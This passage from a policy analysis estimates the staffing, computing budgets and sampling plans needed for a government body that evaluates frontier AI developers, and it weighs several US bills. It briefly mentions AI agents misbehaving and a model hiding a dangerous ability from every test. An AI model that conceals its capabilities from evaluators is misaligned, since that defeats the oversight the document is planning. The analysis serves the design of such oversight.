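Evaluators can learn from incident reports and whistleblowers about problems that neither sampling nor software has found. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations of why AI agents misbehave, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR suggests that the most thorough investigations include experiments in which the developer removes part of a model's training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These experiments would require computing power and cooperation that only the developer could provide.

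Gomez and colleagues cite a less ambitious method for unscheduled audits, which gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Two people working full-time for seven weeks would spend 560 hours on each review. Reviewing twelve incidents a year, the number assumed earlier for six developers, would take 6,720 hours and raise the utilisation of the 33 evaluators from 79% to 96%. Scheduled checks would then be subject to very long waits because the evaluators would have almost no spare time. A body that plans to respond to incidents would need about seven more people to avoid this.

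Whistleblowers cost less. At Cetero Research, a former employee's complaint led to the discovery of false records that years of routine inspections had missed. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding people who reveal thefts or unaccounted-for computing power. Someone would have to screen out the weak or malicious tips that rewards would attract, and the rewards would have to be large to matter to well-paid engineers with shares in the company.

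Neither source helps with a fault that nobody has noticed. If a model hides a dangerous ability from every test, there is no incident to report and no employee who knows about it. Even noticed incidents may fall outside the legal definition. California's, for example, seems to exclude a harmless break-in during a test. Companies with poor monitoring will also find fewer incidents than careful ones, so a body that sent staff only where reports came from would spend most of its time at the most careful companies. It should also check the monitoring of any developer that reports unusually few incidents, starting by planting a few to see whether anyone reports them.

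## Drawing up a staffing plan for six developers

A body that oversees six AI developers could reasonably have 12 evaluators or 100. The three plans in the next table use the base example's figures of 240 assessments a year and 960 hours of checking per evaluator. Evaluators re-perform as many randomly chosen assessments as they have time for and review the documents for the rest. For simplicity, we assume that re-performance catches every serious fault and document review catches none.

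| Evaluators | Assessments re-performed | Chance of finding a single fault | Chance of finding at least one of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 2% | 23% |
| 33 | 61 | 25% | 97% |
| 100 | 240 | 100% | 100% |

Reviewing documents for all 240 assessments would take ten people, so the smallest body can re-perform only a few. The next 21 people can spend almost all their time on re-performance, so the 33-person body does twelve times as much of it with less than three times the staff. Going from 33 people to 100 hardly improves the chance of discovering that developers are careless in general, but it does improve the chance of finding an isolated fault, which the 33-person body would miss three times out of four. Even 100 people would miss a fault that their methods can't reveal.

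A more useful minimum is 19 people, enough to re-perform the 24 assessments that evaluators should check every time and review documents for the other 216. Those 24 cover each developer's most capable new model in four risk areas. With 25 people, the body could also re-perform 16 of the other assessments, chosen at random. That is a small sample, and 16 clean results would still be compatible with a fault rate of about 17%, but it would give the body some way to notice if it was checking the wrong things.

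Some estimates are much higher. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff. They took staffing levels from regulators in other high-risk industries and scaled them to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion. They call this a simplistic first estimate, because the size of an industry doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. For example, revenue could double without adding any models to test. They also assume that one threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors, but 12 people sharing a 400-hour check would finish it in less than a week, so large teams don't by themselves require a large staff.

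### What a small body should drop first

A body with only 12 evaluators needs a different plan from the one in the table. It could re-perform the 24 most important assessments and spend about nine hours reading each of the others, which would use the same 11,520 hours. It would miss some of the incomplete records and wrong sums that a 40-hour review finds, but it would re-perform the assessments where a mistake could do the most damage, instead of five chosen at random.

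The oversight body should therefore cut full document reviews of minor updates and older models first. It can cut reruns of standard tests with a fixed pass mark next, since the company can run them and AI tools can check the logs against its report. After that, the body could hand some work to private auditors. Stein and colleagues suggest that these auditors could examine a company's governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model. They would leave public bodies, or auditors those bodies appoint, to run tests of critical risks that involve sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. The oversight body should choose the private auditors itself, so that they don't depend on the developer for their next contract.

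The body should protect the 24 critical checks, a few random ones and the time it keeps free for incidents. At 80% utilisation, 12 evaluators have 2,880 unbooked hours a year. If each incident investigation took 560 hours, that would cover five of the twelve expected from six developers, but each investigation would lengthen the queue for other checks.

### Where embedded evaluators should sit

Embedded evaluators need time free of scheduled checks. Suppose the body places two at each developer and each keeps half their hours for meetings, logs and conversations. The 33-person body could then re-perform 45 assessments instead of 61, and the 100-person body 224 instead of 240. At the 12-person body, even four embedded evaluators on these terms would use up all the time available for re-performance, so it should rely on visits and on the reports of private embedded teams such as METR's.

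At each developer, one resident should sit with the staff who decide whether a new model is safe enough for employees to use, and the other with the people who monitor AI agents inside the company. Both kinds of work take place before a public release, and outsiders would otherwise learn about them late or not at all. JPMorgan's regulators, for example, had nobody in the office that lost $6 billion. Residents would be much less useful if they sat with the policy staff.

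The residents should report to the oversight body and leave most re-performances to colleagues who work elsewhere. Otherwise, the people who get to know the engineers best would also be the only ones checking their results.

### Turning headcount into a budget

The budget must cover more posts than the number of working evaluators needed, because people leave. If evaluators leave at the same rate as the FDA's trial inspectors, 13% a year, and replacing each one takes six months of recruitment and security clearance and another six months of training, 13% of posts will be vacant or held by trainees at any given time. The table also assumes one manager or support worker for every four evaluator posts.

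| | 12 evaluators | 33 evaluators | 100 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator posts | 14 | 38 | 115 |
| Managers and support staff | 4 | 10 | 29 |
| Staff, at $250,000 each | $4.5 million | $12 million | $36 million |
| Computing, at $100,000 per re-performance | $0.5 million | $6.1 million | $24 million |
| Total a year at these prices | $5 million | $18.1 million | $60 million |
| Total at $500,000 per person and $400,000 per re-performance | $11 million | $48.4 million | $168 million |

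The $250,000 includes overheads, so the salary is lower and may not attract someone an AI company also wants to hire. Developers can offer shares as well as a salary, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public in November. The higher price doubles the cost of every post to show how competing for staff could affect the budget. A body could save money by paying more only to its scarcest specialists, but it might then lose the others.

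Computing could cost as much as the staff. If each re-performance used $400,000 of computing, as METR's investigation at OpenAI did, the 33-person body would spend $24.4 million a year on computing and $24 million on people. An oversight body should pay for its own computing, so that a developer can't limit how much it uses.

Security clearance adds delay as well as cost. Stein and colleagues recommend it for evaluators who examine the inner workings of highly capable models. A body could avoid some of the delay by borrowing people who already work in secure facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the government's classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The centres' agreements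 with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But they have other work to do, and the proposal covers only cyber capabilities, so a body would still have to find its own biologists.

Training matters most at the start. If all 33 evaluators were new and worked at half speed for a year, they would re-perform only 17 assessments, too few to cover the 24 critical ones. Staff can also leave faster than they are hired, as happened at the FAA in fiscal year 2025.

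Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for CAISI, the bill's name for the Commerce Department's testing unit. That is twice the most the unit could receive for fiscal year 2026, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment proposing $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed.

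According to the budget table, CAISI's present $10 million would pay for the 12-person plan at the lower prices, but not quite at the higher ones. With $20 million, it could afford 33 evaluators at the lower prices if it spent almost nothing on its other duties. With $100 million, it could afford 33 evaluators even at the higher prices, or 100 at the lower ones. Obernolte's figure therefore looks closer to the cost of serious checking.

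More money might not be enough, because the bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. If the cap stays below the number of evaluators CAISI needs, CAISI could spend a larger budget on computers and contractors but couldn't hire enough permanent experts.

### Appropriation, fees or a levy

Congressional funding doesn't come directly from the companies under review, so evaluators have one less reason to be lenient. But Congress can cut it in any year, and experienced evaluators may leave if they expect a cut. The funding also doesn't grow when developers release more models than expected.

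Revenue from a per-model fee would grow with the number of releases. Spread over 24 released models, the $18.1 million plan would cost about $754,000 per model, far less than a drug company pays the FDA for a major application. But developers could avoid the fee by calling a new model an update or keeping it for internal use. The body would then have the least money to evaluate the models that outsiders know least about.

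A yearly levy on developers' spending would cover internal models too. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a very large developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Six companies that just met the spending threshold would together spend $20 billion a year, so a levy of 0.1% would raise $20 million. The most expensive plan in the budget table would need a levy of 0.84%.

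The levy is the best of the three for a permanent body, if the law fixes the rate and makes payment compulsory whatever the evaluators find. The body would also need an appropriation for the first year or two, because it has to hire people before it can start work. Large banks already pay for their own regulators, and the sums here are small compared with what developers spend on AI, though developers may still object.

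### What the proposals in Congress would require

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It gives no headcount or budget for any of them. The numbers in the next table are estimates from the base example, with four risk areas tested for each model and document reviews for everything else.

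| Proposal | What evaluators would do | Who would employ them | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Assess developers' safety frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards | Licensed private organisations | 10, if they only review documents |
| MONITOR Act | Verify a model's safety before the government licenses its release | Independent private organisations | 46, for 24 released models |
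| SAFE AI Act draft | Test models inside companies before internal use or release | The government | 70, for 36 models and two residents per developer |
| Amodei's outline | Test models and work inside companies | Agencies, licensed private organisations or both | 70, on the same assumptions |

The FRONTIER Act could work with the fewest evaluators because much of the work it requires is reviewing developers' procedures. Under the July text, the largest developers would need an assessment from a licensed verification organisation. A wider group of large developers would also have to hire a third party every year to audit whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

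One clause in the July text could make verifiers stricter, because reporting a doubtful result would be safer for them than ignoring it. A verification organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This penalty would depend on someone discovering the failure. The text also counts protection as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and a specialist in biological weapons has no special ability to judge its economic benefits.

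The supply of evaluators is a bigger problem. The July text requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which could be difficult for Accenture after its joint investment with Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees in all, fewer than the 46 evaluators that the MONITOR Act might need. Khan argues that with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. That seems right while there are so few developers.

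Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a late check would delay the release, whereas under OpenAI's proposal the model could be released unchecked. Developers would then have a reason to want a well-staffed evaluator, but also a reason to press for shorter checks. The government would need to publish how long checks took to show whether it had provided more staff or shortened the checks. In September, Schiff also called for independent monitors within AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Two resident monitors at each developer would raise the estimate from 46 evaluators to 52.

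The SAFE AI Act draft would need the most government staff. Its 70 evaluators would cost about $40 million a year at the lower prices and $109 million at the higher ones, compared with the $20 million a year in the separate CAISI bill. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises strong government oversight but mentions no staff or funding. Unless the final bill provides both, the government will not be able to carry out all the duties the bill assigns.

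The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Someone would have to measure that growth, and METR needed about 1,100 hours to estimate the pace of research at Anthropic. Repeating that estimate once a year at six developers would take seven more evaluators. Repeating it every quarter would take 28 more, and the body would then need almost 100 people.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. They have a point, since developers could release several generations of models in that time. But recruiting and clearing evaluators, then training them for up to a year, would also take about 18 months. An earlier start would give a new body duties it couldn't perform. The delay makes sense only if hiring begins immediately, which again requires money. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model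 by emergency order would begin almost at once, so a few experienced evaluators would be needed from the start to advise on when to use it.

Amodei's outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves without people, and control over the pace of progress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release. Stanton does not give a number of evaluators or a budget.

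Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that could improve later models. A team of five needs about that long for one 400-hour re-performance, so checking a single model in all four risk areas before the wait ended would take 20 evaluators, all free on the day training finished. That is most of a 33-person body. A waiting period helps evaluators only if it is long enough for the available staff, and two weeks is probably too short for any existing body.

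These proposals may not become law soon. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. California may act first. Hashim and colleagues report that a review commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns, and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, plans to work on the review's recommendations from January. The state also proposed independent monitors for AI labs. Because the federal bills would leave stronger state laws in force, the federal government and California could compete for the same evaluators.

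### Warning signs in any plan

A plan that looks adequate can fail within a year, so whoever funds the body should ask for the six readings below every quarter. They need to be read together because, for example, halving the time for each check would clear a backlog but might also reduce the number of faults found. Small staff losses also do more damage than they seem to, because the remaining evaluators still have to do the document reviews. If seven of the 33 evaluators left, the others would re-perform 42 assessments instead of 61.

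The thresholds are rules of thumb for a body of roughly this size. A new body may fail to meet them for good reasons, particularly the threshold on delayed releases, since it may not have found a serious problem yet.

| What to ask | Reading that should cause alarm | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the backlog? | The wait has grown for two quarters in a row, or models come out before their checks finish | Work is arriving faster than evaluators can do it |
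| What share of assessments do evaluators re-perform? | Less than 10% | They can't cover every developer's most capable model |
| How many faults do they find per check? | None in 60 re-performances, or a sudden fall after a change of leadership or budget | They are missing faults or leaving them out of reports, which planted faults would help to show |
| How many posts are vacant? | More than 20%, or every post in one speciality | The published headcount overstates what the body can do |
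| Who draws the sample? | The developer, or evaluators using a list that only the developer has checked | The weakest assessments may never be eligible for selection |
| Has a finding ever delayed a release? | Never, although evaluators have reported serious faults before release | Findings arrive too late, or nobody has to act on them |
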